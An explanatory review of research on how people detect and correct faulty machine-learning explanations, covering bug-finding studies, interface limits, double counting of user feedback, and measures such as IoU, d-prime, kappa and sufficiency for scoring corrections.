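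People may also do better when asked to search for bugs rather than just rate a model. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour each with a faulty classifier of ten bird species. In its training data, every photograph of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other bird appeared with one. The practitioners had heat maps, lists of the features the classifier used, a search tool and notes on what an ornithologist would look for. They found 3.5 bugs on average, where a bug counted as half if they couldn't suggest a fix. The researchers raised four specific failures during the session, so the average probably includes bugs that people would have missed on their own. Three experienced practitioners, whom the researchers left out of their plots, found fewer than two.

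The practitioners tended to overlook bad reasons behind correct predictions, although these are the cases in which a correction offers the most over a label. They started from the classifier's errors, and some assumed that any feature highlighted for a correct prediction must be valid. Another practitioner saw signs of a general colour bias in a few images, found more images that seemed to confirm it and stopped looking for other bugs. Some reconsidered when the researchers reminded them that correct predictions can have bad reasons.

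### Knowing a better reason

People often know which features matter. In *Interactive Elicitation of Knowledge on Feature Relevance Improves Predictions* (2016), 23 participants told a model which features were relevant, and each participant's feedback made its predictions more accurate. On average, the share of variation the model could explain rose from about 7% to 16%. The dataset was small, and human knowledge should help most when data is scarce.

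Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People can be unaware that something influenced them, and they explain their behaviour using general theories about plausible causes. On this view, a doctor who says "I diagnosed pneumonia because of this shadow" may be offering a plausible theory rather than remembering what led to the diagnosis. The claim was controversial, and *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objected that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively and that their data might reflect what participants thought the experimenters wanted.

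Even if Nisbett and Wilson were right, many corrections would still convey knowledge. A radiologist can say that a hospital tag is no evidence of pneumonia by knowing about tags and pneumonia, without knowing how radiologists think. The correction requires a general theory of causes, and that theory has to be true. The problem is more serious when expertise is largely perceptual. An experienced radiologist may recognise a disease at a glance and diagnose it correctly, but could still be wrong about which part of the image led to the diagnosis. It is therefore safer to ask "is this evidence of the disease?" than "what made you decide?"

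Rozenblit and Keil (2002) found a different limit, the illusion of explanatory depth. In their experiment, as described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated how well they understood how 48 things worked, such as zips and can openers. After writing step-by-step explanations of four of them, they rated their understanding lower. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests this may be because people mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts work together.

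Pointing at evidence is closer to stating a fact than to explaining a mechanism. A birdwatcher can know that beak size separates two species without knowing why their beaks differ. We might therefore expect people to be less overconfident when they highlight a region than when they write out why it matters or how two features interact. This is an extrapolation, because none of this work asked people to correct a model. Requiring people to write down why a feature is irrelevant before they strike it out might also be useful, because some might discover that they don't know.

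A person can also know that a reason is wrong without knowing the right one, like the plant biologist who ruled out the agar. Their correction still conveys partial knowledge.

### What the interface leaves out

The person looking at the red sports car may want to say that the car is good evidence of wealth but its colour is not. If the interface only accepts boxes, they can reject the whole car or none of it. The practitioners Balayn and colleagues interviewed before the bird study talked about things ("cactus"), attributes ("green"), combinations ("green cactus") and absences ("not cactus"), but a box can't show which of these a person means.

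Absences are difficult even in text, where the units are words and the colour problem doesn't arise. Suppose a filter for fraudulent bank emails has learned that genuine messages usually contain the customer's name. The feature x is 1 if the name appears and 0 if it doesn't, and its weight in the fraud score is −3. Many attribution methods multiply a feature's weight by its value. In a message without the name, this gives −3 × 0 = 0, so the name's attribution is zero, although adding the name would lower the fraud score by 3. LIME doesn't show the effect either, because it only removes words that are already there.

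A method that compares each feature with its average does better. If 60% of all messages contain the name, its absence contributes −3 × (0 − 0.6) = +1.8 to the score. But the message still has no word to highlight or strike out, so the interface would need a separate list of missing words.

Other valid features never appear because the model doesn't use them. If an interface only lets people strike words out, they can't tell the model that it ignored the best evidence. Teso and colleagues point out that EluciDebug, the email program described earlier, let people add words that the classifier was ignoring. The problem can be harder with images. The bird classifier of Balayn and colleagues had learned to recognise pine grosbeaks by their red plumage, but only the males are red, and it confused the yellow females with American goldfinches. Plumage is the right place to look, so a person could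 not fix this by moving the highlighted region. Five practitioners suggested adding classes, for example by separating male and female grosbeaks. That is a good correction, but a mask can't express it because it changes the task.

More expressive interfaces take more effort to use. Only half of the practitioners used the search tool, which could handle combinations and absences, and some felt overwhelmed at first by everything the interface offered. Kulesza and colleagues proposed design principles for explanatory debugging under which explanations should be as complete as possible but not overwhelm the user, and Teso and colleagues note the same tension between these principles.

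### From the correction to the model

Suppose the person draws a box around the red sports car to object to its colour. A gradient penalty will reduce the influence of every pixel in the box, so the network will learn to ignore the car as well. CAIPI could do better by adding copies of the picture in which the car is blue, white or green and the label is the same. These copies would train the network to ignore colour while still using the car as evidence. But making them requires the information that colour was the problem, which the box alone doesn't contain. A follow-up question could supply it but would take more of the person's time.

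Another of Kulesza's principles is to always honour feedback, because people may stop giving it if they see no effect. Nobody can guarantee that a correction will change a neural network as intended. The one trained on ordinary colour photographs of sugar beet leaves never fully stopped using the background, even after correction. Someone who had corrected it would see much the same heat map again and might wrongly conclude that their objection was mistaken.

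### Counting the same evidence twice

The update can also go wrong by treating a person's answer as independent of the training data. Suppose "steel" happens to predict good reviews in a small dataset, and a model learns this pattern. A person with no prior opinion is shown the pattern, finds it plausible and agrees. If the software treats the agreement as new evidence, the model becomes more confident in a pattern that only the original dataset supports. *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) calls this double use of data.

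Their remedy assumes that people combine what they already know with what the model shows them according to Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The software can then work backwards. If the model shows a probability m that a word is relevant, and the person answers with a probability r, the person's own contribution A is given by

A / (1 − A) = [r / (1 − r)] ÷ [m / (1 − m)]

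An A of 0.5 means that the person has added nothing. Suppose m is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If the person also answers 0.8, dividing their odds by the model's gives 1 to 1, so A is 0.5 and the model stays at 0.8. Software that treated the answer as independent evidence would multiply the odds to get 16 to 1 and raise the probability to 0.94. If the person answers 0.9, or 9 to 1, their own contribution is 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 to 1, and the model moves to 0.9. Multiplying the odds would move it to 0.97.

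Daee and colleagues tested this on a linear model that predicted the star ratings of kitchen products from the words in Amazon reviews. The model learned from only 500 reviews but considered 824 words and phrases, so chance patterns were likely. They recruited 48 students and researchers, who used sliders to rate how likely each of 70 words was to be relevant, and analysed the answers of 45. The sliders started at zero for 23 of the 45 and at the model's own estimates for the other 22.

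| Mean squared error on new reviews | Sliders started at zero | Sliders started at the model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 1.835 | 1.835 |
| Feedback taken as independent | 1.749 | 1.744 |
| Feedback corrected for double counting | not applicable | 1.705 |

The correction improved the predictions for all 22 people who had seen the model's estimates. Their answers also correlated more strongly with those estimates (0.46) than the answers of people who had not seen them (0.33), as we would expect if they had borrowed from the model. The differences for single words are weaker evidence of borrowing. People who saw the model's estimate of 0.20 for "heavy" averaged 0.36, compared with 0.52 for people who didn't. But the two groups' answers differed significantly at the 5% level for only four of the 70 words, about as many as chance would produce.

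The correction may also remove too much. People who never saw the estimates still partly agreed with them, presumably because both were partly right. In the group that did see them, the correlation fell to about zero after the correction, which therefore probably removed some real agreement along with the agreement borrowed from the estimates. Ten of the 22 said they had not paid much attention to the estimates, yet their predictions improved too. They may have relied on the estimates without realising it, as Nisbett and Wilson would suggest, or the correction may help for some other reason. Daee and colleagues acknowledge that people are not fully rational, and that a slider's starting position can pull answers towards it.

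This remedy is hard to apply to corrections of a heat map, because it needs one probability from the model and another from the person, and a mask records only what the person marked. If a radiologist leaves a highlighted region as it is, the mask doesn't show whether they recognised the evidence or deferred to the network. Asking radiologists to mark the evidence before they see the heat map would keep their judgement separate from the network's, but then they would no longer be correcting the network's reasons.

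## How to score a correction

To find out whether people convey knowledge through their corrections, researchers have to score the corrections themselves, because an improvement in the model doesn't prove that the corrections were good. They usually compare each correction with a reference explanation, such as the region that an expert marked on the same X-ray.

### Comparing regions

Suppose a network highlights a region M, a person changes it to H, and the reference is G. Let |G| be the size of G in pixels or words, G ∩ H the part that G and H share, and G ∪ H everything that either of them covers. Researchers can then calculate:

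- coverage = |G ∩ H| / |G|, the share of the reference that the person marked
- precision = |G ∩ H| / |H|, the share of the person's region that lies inside the reference
- intersection over union (IoU) = |G ∩ H| / |G ∪ H|, which is 1 only if G and H are identical
- agreement with the model = |M ∩ H| / |M|, the share of the model's region that the person kept
- gain = the score of H minus the score of M, with coverage, precision or IoU as the score

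*Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) uses coverage, precision and IoU to compare a network's highlighted region with a human annotation. The same formulas work when a person's answer replaces the network's highlighted region.

Anyone can get a coverage of 1 by drawing a box around the whole image, or a precision of 1 by marking a single pixel that is sure to be in the reference. Both tricks lower the IoU, but you can't tell from the IoU alone whether someone marked too much or too little. If G has an area of 100, a box of 25 inside it has an IoU of 0.25, and so does a box of 400 that surrounds it. The difference matters when the answer becomes a mask for what a network should ignore. In Ghitu and colleagues' tests, masks that were too large did more harm than masks that were too small, so precision probably matters more than coverage for this use.

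In a small example, the reference box, the model's box and the person's corrected box are each 10 by 10 pixels. The model's box is five pixels too far right and five too low, so it shares 5 × 5 = 25 pixels with the reference. The person moves it to two pixels too far right and two too low, which raises the overlap to 8 × 8 = 64 pixels. Coverage is now 0.64, and precision is the same because the boxes are equally large. The corrected box and the reference together cover 100 + 100 − 64 = 136 pixels, so the IoU is 64/136, or 0.47. The correction raises coverage by 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39, but it raises IoU by only 0.33, from 25/175 = 0.14, so a reported gain is hard to interpret unless the researchers name the measure.

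In this example H and M share 7 × 7 = 49 pixels, so agreement with the model is 0.49. If the model's box had been five pixels too far left and five too high, coverage, IoU and gain would be the same, but H and M would share only 3 × 3 = 9 pixels and agreement would be 0.09. Agreement therefore measures how far the person departed from the model but not whether they were right to do so.

Some researchers use a cutoff to score overlap as either right or wrong. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of language datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label, counts a marked passage as a match if its IoU with a reference passage is above 0.5. Two boxes of equal size need to share about two-thirds of their area to pass. By that rule, the person in the example failed, and leaving the box where it was would have scored no worse.

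Many attribution methods give every pixel a score, so someone also has to choose a cut-off to define the region M. In one analysis, Boggust and colleagues kept the pixels whose gradients were more than one standard deviation above the average. A lower cut-off would have enlarged M and changed the agreement and the gain, even if people's answers stayed the same.

The reference can cover too much. Boggust and colleagues used boxes drawn around whole objects, and found that some correct predictions relied on only part of the object, such as a dog's face. A birdwatcher who marks only the beak would get low coverage against a box around the whole bird. There may also be nothing to mark. A comment that attacks nobody contains no words that show the absence of an attack, so G is empty and coverage is 0/0.

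### The person who confirms everything

Someone who accepts every explanation adds no knowledge but can still score well. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, showed people 40 blurred photographs, each with a box that an image classifier had supposedly placed around a face. Participants could confirm the box or move it, but they couldn't resize it, which stopped them from inflating their coverage with a huge box. The box fitted the face exactly in 24 photographs, overlapped it by a quarter in eight, and missed it in eight. A person who confirmed every box would therefore have an average coverage of

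(24 × 1 + 8 × 0.25 + 8 × 0) / 40 = 0.65

The participants averaged about 0.76, but confirming every box would have scored 0.65. Confirming a box makes H identical to M, so a person's average gain is their average score minus the score for confirming everything, or about 0.11 here. The largest possible gain was 0.35. If a study reports only the 0.76, readers can't tell how much of it came from the people and how much from the boxes they started with.

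Designers of job tests have the same problem when they let candidates use an AI assistant, since a candidate can paste in the task and send back the reply. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, call the success rate of such shortcuts the AI floor. If people who lack the skill still pass a question with probability b, then the overall chance of passing is

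P = b + (1 − b) × F

where F is the chance that the person can do the human part of the task. For someone with an even chance of doing it, the question yields only (1 − b)/(1 + b) as much information about their skill as a question with no floor. When b is 0.5 this is one third, so the test needs three times as many questions to be equally precise.

Peh and colleagues also argue that the floor should come from the strongest low-effort strategy, not the simplest. For corrections, the simplest strategy is to confirm everything. Always moving the box to the middle might do better if most of the faces are near the middle of the photograph, and a person who has heard about hospital tags could mask the corners of every X-ray without looking at it. Researchers can run such strategies as short programs before recruiting anyone.

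They could also lower the floor by using only faulty explanations. Confirming the 16 badly placed boxes in the face experiment would score 0.125. But participants would soon learn that every box needed moving, and the study could no longer show whether they notice bad reasons. It also couldn't show whether they damage good explanations, so the test has to include good ones too.

### Deciding whether to correct

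Overlap mixes two abilities: noticing that an explanation is faulty and knowing how to repair it. Signal detection theory can measure the noticing separately. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe it as applicable wherever people have to tell two types of stimuli apart, and here the two types are faulty and sound explanations. A hit is a faulty explanation that the person changes, and a false alarm is a sound one that they change. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is

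d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The theory assumes that each explanation gives the person some impression of how faulty it is. These impressions vary, but on average they are stronger for faulty explanations, and d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that the person can't tell faulty explanations from sound ones.

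A second number, the criterion, describes how strong the impression must be before the person acts:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means reluctance to correct and a negative c means eagerness. Imagine two people who each review 16 faulty explanations and 24 sound ones:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty explanations changed | 12 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Sound explanations changed | 6 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
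| Right decisions | 75% | 75% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | 0.69 |

Ana and Ben are equally accurate and almost equally sensitive, but Ben waits for stronger evidence before objecting. He misses twice as many faults as Ana, and she objects to three times as many good reasons as he does. A developer should choose between them based on the training method. False alarms could be harmful with a gradient penalty, which suppresses valid features too.

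A person who confirms everything has no hits and no false alarms, so d′ can't be computed, because z(0) is minus infinity. Peh and colleagues apply the standard correction of adding a half to each count and one to each total. The hit rate becomes 0.5/17 and the false-alarm rate 0.5/25, which gives a d′ of 0.16 and a c of 1.97. For a person who changes everything, d′ is −0.16 and c is −1.97. Both d′ values would be exactly 0 if there were equal numbers of faulty and sound explanations. Average coverage would have made the confirmer look fairly competent, but d′ shows that neither person can tell good explanations from bad ones.

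The interface itself may shift the criterion. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present among 16 words. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation (−0.34, compared with −0.19 for a recommendation alone). People with more knowledge of the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. The participants did not correct explanations, and their task was very different from reading an X-ray. Still, a study that compared two correction interfaces on accuracy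 alone could miss such a shift.

To use d′, researchers also need a rule for which boxes count as faulty. A box that misses the face clearly does, but it is less clear whether one that covers 90% of it should. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection to study how people catch AI errors. They point out that detecting unfair outputs likewise requires someone to choose a standard of fairness first. Researchers also need a rule for small movements. Pesenti and colleagues told participants to move a box if it could be even slightly better placed, so moving a perfect box by two pixels should hardly count as a false alarm. Researchers need to report the gain alongside d′ because a hit is not always an improvement, since a person may notice a bad box and move it somewhere equally bad.

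### Whether two people give the same answer

If two radiologists mark different regions of the same X-ray, at least one of them disagrees with any reference we choose. Counting matching decisions is the simplest way to measure how far people agree, but it can greatly overstate their agreement. Suppose two annotators each mark four words of a 20-word sentence as evidence, and two of those words are the same. They agree on those two words and on the 14 that neither marked, or 80% of the sentence. If they had marked no words in common, they would still agree on 12 of the 20.

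Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each annotator marks 20% of the words. If they chose words at random, both would mark a given word 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and both would leave it unmarked 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so chance agreement is 68%. Observed agreement is 80%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they marked no words in common, kappa would be −0.25.

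Kappa still depends on how much irrelevant text surrounds the evidence. If the same annotators made the same marks in a 200-word document, raw agreement would rise to 98% and kappa to 0.49, although their choices would be no more alike. The IoU between their marks is 2/6, or 0.33, in both cases.

DeYoung and colleagues measured annotator agreement on six of their datasets and report average kappas from 0.62 to 0.85, so people can agree fairly well about which words are evidence. The figures are probably a little high, because for three of the datasets the researchers compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own marks. The highest figure comes from only 24 documents.

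Agreement is harder to interpret once people have seen the model's explanation. Two people who confirm every explanation give identical answers and have a kappa of 1, but their agreement comes entirely from the model. Researchers can reduce this problem by calculating kappa only for items where the explanation was faulty, or by having a separate group mark the evidence without seeing any explanation.

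A person's answers should also be consistent over time. To measure this test-retest consistency, researchers show the same items again after a few weeks and calculate the IoU or kappa between the old answers and the new ones. They have to show the same highlighted regions both times, because LIME picks its altered copies at random and a second run may highlight different words, which would change the question. Low consistency means that a single answer is weak evidence of what the person knows, but consistent answers can still be wrong, since a person can make the same mistake twice.

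Asking more questions can compensate for some inconsistency. Classical test theory, which Peh and colleagues summarise, treats a score as a true value plus random error and defines reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from true differences between people. If a test has reliability ρ, a test k times as long has reliability kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). A 20-image test with a reliability of 0.5 would reach 0.67 with 40 images and 0.8 with 80. The extra images should be varied, because research on performance tests has found that people's scores depend heavily on which tasks they get.

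### Scoring without a reference

Often nobody knows the right explanation, as with the infected beet leaves that had no visible spots. One response is to ask the model, by measuring how its prediction changes when it loses the marked evidence or sees nothing else. DeYoung and colleagues define two such measures, where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to its predicted label, x is the whole text and r is the marked part, which researchers call a rationale:

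comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to a film review being positive. If the probability falls to 30% without the marked words, comprehensiveness is 0.60. If it is 85% with only the marked words, sufficiency is 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are better. Some later papers reverse the sufficiency scale so that higher is better, which makes it easy to misread a table.

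DeYoung and colleagues designed these measures to test whether a model's explanation is faithful, and the measures are reasonable for that purpose. Their results also show that a faithful explanation and a human one can differ. On film reviews, a model's attention weights agreed more closely than LIME's scores with the words people had marked (0.42 against 0.28 on a measure of how well the scores rank the marked words above the rest). But the words LIME picked out had more influence on the prediction, with a comprehensiveness of 0.19 against 0.13.

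If researchers use the same measures to score a person's correction, they assume that a good human reason must also be useful to the model. A model with a bug breaks this assumption. Imagine that the newsgroup classifier is 95% sure that a message comes from the atheism group. Without the header word "Posting" its confidence drops to 50%, and with "Posting" alone it is 93%. A user who rejects "Posting" and marks a sentence about the existence of God has given a better reason. But if the classifier hardly uses that sentence, its confidence might be 94% without the sentence and 55% with nothing else:

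| Marked evidence | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "Posting" | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| The sentence about God | 0.01 | 0.40 |

The spurious word scores better on both measures. A person who confirmed the classifier's explanation would score better than one who corrected it, and the gap would grow with the model's reliance on "Posting".

### When good reasons don't help the model

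Models without an obvious bug can also be unreliable for scoring human rationales. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) applied both measures to words and sentences that people had marked as evidence in six datasets. They found that these rationales did not necessarily score well, and that the results varied with the model. RoBERTa, a neural language model, was the most accurate of the four they tried, but in five of the six datasets the human rationales were less sufficient for it than for at least one much simpler classifier.

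Sometimes the annotator made the mistake. In one item, the claim was that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, but the annotator didn't mark the album's title, and the rest of the marked text proves nothing without it. In another, the annotator marked only one of the two insults in an angry comment. The model's confidence that the comment was an attack was just as high with the marked insult alone as with the full comment, but removing that insult barely changed it because the other insult was still there.

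In other cases the problem was the measure. One item paired "A man sits on a couch" with "The man is laying down on the couch", and the annotator marked "sits" and "laying". Those two words are exactly where the sentences conflict, but the model lost almost all its confidence when given only them. The measure can also score a rationale too high. An empty rationale for a friendly comment scored 0.97 out of 1 for sufficiency (Carton and colleagues use the version in which higher is better). The model classified comments as harmless unless the text it was given contained an attack, so it could make this prediction without any text.

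Carton and colleagues correct for such default answers by comparing each rationale with an empty one:

normalised sufficiency = (S(r) − S(nothing)) / (1 − S(nothing))

where S is sufficiency on the version where 1 is best. The empty rationale for the friendly comment now scores 0 instead of 0.97. This is the same idea as subtracting the score for confirming everything, with the model's default in place of the model's explanation.

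A model trained only on whole texts may also do badly on fragments simply because they are unfamiliar. To check this, Carton and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the marked words alone. In four of the six datasets, this version classified the marked words more accurately than the version trained on full texts. In three of those four, it was also more accurate than a model trained and tested on full texts. So some reasons that had looked insufficient did contain enough information, but the model had to be trained on marked words to use it.

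Written explanations show the same dependence on training. Yao, Sen and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied hate speech) tested human explanations from five datasets in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023). They objected to treating human explanations as a gold standard, partly because two people can explain the same answer correctly in quite different words. Instead, they measured whether a language model answered more accurately when it could read the explanation. Their results for the model T5 on four of the datasets were:

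| Dataset and task | No explanations | Explanations at test time only | Explanations in training and at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA, common-sense questions | 57% | 75% | 99% |
| CoS-E 1.11, common-sense questions | 61% | 61% | 80% |
| e-SNLI, how two sentences relate | 91% | 68% | 98% |
| ComVE, which sentence defies common sense | 88% | 53% | 95% |

For e-SNLI, the same human explanations lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points or raised it by 7, depending on whether the model had trained with them. On ComVE, a model that hadn't trained with explanations scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Yao and colleagues suspect that the models handled negation poorly, because people often explain why something is absurd by saying what is not the case, which works well when the listener is another person.

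Earlier researchers had often used only the change from the first column of results to the second, called the simulatability score. Yao and colleagues add to it the change from the first column to the third. For e-SNLI the sum is −0.231 + 0.074 = −0.157, which is negative even though the explanations helped once the model had learned to read them. The combined score ranked the five datasets in the same order for T5 and for another model, BART, while two of them swapped places under the simulatability score. Consistent rankings are useful for comparing datasets, but they don't show that the score measures the quality of an explanation. Yao and colleagues warn that people may not judge explanations with a higher score to be better.

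The near-perfect results in the last column also need some caution, because the people who explained the answers usually knew which one was correct and their explanations may reveal it. Yao and colleagues also used ECQA and an earlier version of CoS-E to test models that had trained with explanations but had to answer without them. These models did worse than models that had never seen an explanation, because they had learned to rely on the explanations. This seriously limits explanation-based feedback, since a corrected model normally has to work on new items that nobody has explained.

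So a correction can help a model a great deal even when the reason for it is bad, or fail to help when the reason is good. If there is no reference for scoring reasons, building one seems better than relying on whether the model improves. Researchers can have several experts mark the evidence independently before seeing the heat map, then compare each participant with the majority of the others. They can also plant a fault, as Adebayo and colleagues did with tags on X-rays, so that they know what people ought to reject. If neither is possible, they can still test a person's answer by replacing the feature that person struck out and asking other experts whether the label should change. If the experts say no, the objection was probably right, whatever the model does.

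### Satisfaction and trust

Many studies ask people what they think of an explanation, but these ratings don't measure whether people understood it, because a person can be satisfied with an explanation they have misread. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 user studies, describes an earlier scheme that separates the quality of an explanation, people's satisfaction with it, their understanding of the system and their performance with the system.

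Two measures with the same name can measure different things. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 12 people ranked explanations of fact-checks by "coverage", meaning whether each one captured all the important information. The paper also has an automatic coverage score that counts overlap with passages extracted beforehand, so an explanation could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

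Trust is even less suitable as a score for corrections, because more of it isn't always better. Pesenti and colleagues asked participants to rate statements such as "The model is very reliable" from 1 to 7. Someone who found 16 misplaced boxes among 40 has good reason to give a low rating, while someone who noticed none might give a 7. The researchers also treat agreement with the model as a behavioural sign of trust, but a careful person will often agree with a model that is usually right. High agreement suggests misplaced trust only on the items where the model is wrong.

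Asking people how well they corrected the model has a similar weakness. Peh and colleagues note that self-reports measure people's beliefs about their skill rather than the skill itself. Ratings are more useful for learning whether people found the task tedious or would do it again, since a method that needs hundreds of corrections will fail if people stop after ten.

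## What people say when asked to correct an explanation

The workers who improved the newsgroup classifier could only remove words, and most later systems are nearly as restrictive. Of the 15 studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni surveyed, ten accepted labels, a choice of words, or both, and only one accepted reasoning about how words combine. These limits reflect what the algorithms can use, which may be quite different from what people want to say.

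In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007) gave 13 students pens and printed emails so that their feedback would not be limited. The emails came from an employee of the American energy company Enron, who had sorted them into folders called Personal, Resumé, Bankrupt and Enron News. Two simple learning algorithms had also sorted 122 of these emails, one using rules and the other, naive Bayes, adding up a weight for each word. Each printout showed the predicted folder and a reason for it: the rule that applied, the words that counted most for and against the folder, or a similar email from the training data.

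None of the students had a background in computer science. They looked through 40 sorted messages to get used to the folders, then spent 15 minutes with each kind of explanation, thinking aloud and writing whatever they liked on the paper. They made 331 criticisms and suggestions:

| What the students wanted | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Different words | Look for "changes" and "policy" | 53% |
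| A different weight for a word | "Payroll" should come before "year" | 12% |
| A different way of reading the text | Recognise web addresses | 10% |
| Combinations | Treat a first and last name as one clue | 5% |
| Relations between messages or people | File a reply with the message it answers | 4% |
| Other, mostly changes to the algorithm | Allow "not" in the rules | 16% |

These shares depend partly on what the students saw. Word lists prompted 69% of the comments about weights, and similar messages prompted 63% of the comments about combinations.

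The researchers also classified the knowledge behind each comment. Common sense, such as that "policy" is a business word, accounted for 36%. Knowledge of English, such as the difference between "resume" and "resumé", accounted for 30%. Only 15% required knowledge of Enron, such as that Ken Lay was its chief executive, and the rest were mostly too vague to classify. So people without special expertise could contribute a lot. But language models now learn much of this from ordinary text, so a similar study today might collect less knowledge that is new to the model.

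The students also made mistakes. They disagreed with the predicted folder 28% of the time, and the mailbox's owner had agreed with them in about four out of five of these cases. For another 22% of messages, neither the student nor the algorithm chose the owner's folder. The owner may have known something that wasn't in the email, or may have misfiled it.

Some complaints were about the explanation rather than the algorithm. One student objected that "points" was the only word linking two messages. The algorithm had used all the words, but the explanation showed only the most heavily weighted ones that the messages shared. Acting on this objection would have meant changing the classifier to fix a fault it didn't have.

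Stumpf and colleagues estimated that existing algorithms could use about half of the comments. The usable comments were changes to words, weights or combinations, based on knowledge of English or common sense. But a classifier that processes one message at a time cannot file a reply with its original message.

### Feeding the comments to a classifier

Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues followed up in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (2009) by using the students' comments on words and weights to train naive Bayes classifiers. They kept only two folders, Personal and Enron News, with 50 messages for training, 11 that students had reviewed and 371 for testing.

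Their first method turned comments into constraints. If a student rejected a word or lowered its weight, the researchers deleted the word. If a student proposed a word or raised its weight, the classifier had to give the word a positive weight for that folder and treat it as at least as predictive as the ten best words the student had not chosen.

The second method, user co-training, treated the student as another classifier. To score each folder for an unsorted message, the software counted how many of the student's chosen words for that folder appeared in the message, then multiplied the count by the naive Bayes classifier's confidence in the folder. It added the ten messages with the clearest top-scoring folder to the training data, labeled with that folder. The students' words therefore affected the classifier's weights only indirectly, through the examples it learned from.

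Averaged over the students, the share of test messages in the right folder was:

| Method | Comments on word lists | Comments on similar messages |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected folders only, no comments | 64% | 64% |
| Comments as constraints | 59% | 61% |
| User co-training | 77% | 68% |
| Putting every message in Personal | 76% | 76% |

The same information improved the classifier with user co-training but made it worse with the other method. The improvement was statistically significant for comments on word lists but not for comments on similar messages. The students had also understood similar messages least well, and only four of the 13 could use them to predict where the algorithm would put a new email.

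The gain is less impressive than it looks, as the last row of the table shows. The owner had filed 283 of the 371 test messages under Personal, so a program that filed every message there would have scored 76%. The comments clearly changed the classifier, but afterwards it scored hardly better than that program would have.

Stumpf and colleagues give several reasons why the constraints failed. Students tended to propose obvious words that the classifier had already learned, such as "enron" for Enron News. They also commented on only a small fraction of the words it used, and some constraints pushed the classifier's other settings to worse values. The rule about the ten best unchosen words may also have contributed, because a student who writes down "policy" is calling it a useful clue without claiming that it is at least as good as every word they left out.

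### The reason that looks wrong

People leave out even more when the explanation is a chart. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) recruited 36 people on Mechanical Turk to help train a model that used census records of age, education, occupation and so on to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. The participants first practised on 20 records and had a document with income statistics. They then answered 20 questions for a model that had just started learning and 20 for one that had already learned from 200 answers. Each question was about the record the model was least certain about.

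One group of 12 saw only the record and judged the income. Another 12 also saw the model's prediction. The last 12 saw the prediction and a bar chart of the five features that had influenced it most, and could write comments on both. They commented in 258 of 480 trials, and 142 of these comments contained enough information to use:

| Kind of comment | Number |
|---|---|
| Change a feature's weight | 81 |
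| Remove a feature, reverse its effect or add one | 28 |
| Rank or compare features | 12 |
| Combine or relate features | 10 |
| Question how the features add up to a decision | 6 |
| Point out that the explanation has changed | 5 |

A comment about weights typically mentioned one feature, and none mentioned more than four. People picked out whatever looked most wrong, such as "too much weight put into being married". When they commented on removing or reversing a feature, they often expressed surprise, especially about race or gender. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni connect this to Miller's finding that people explain selectively and usually give causes rather than probabilities.

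The chart made people consider more features. Participants who saw only the prediction mostly wrote about the person's job, which was not always the feature that most influenced the prediction. But if someone comments on only one of five bars, it is unclear whether they approve of the other four. Software that counts silence as approval could record four judgements the participant never made.

Interface design can remove much of this difficulty, because people will say more if asked. Daee and colleagues, for instance, asked people to estimate how likely a feature was to be relevant, instead of waiting for them to object. In *Interactive Elicitation of Knowledge on Feature Relevance Improves Predictions*, a program used a person's earlier answers to choose which features to ask about next, and this worked significantly better than choosing them at random. Such interfaces should include a "don't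 know" option, since people may answer a direct question even when they have no idea.

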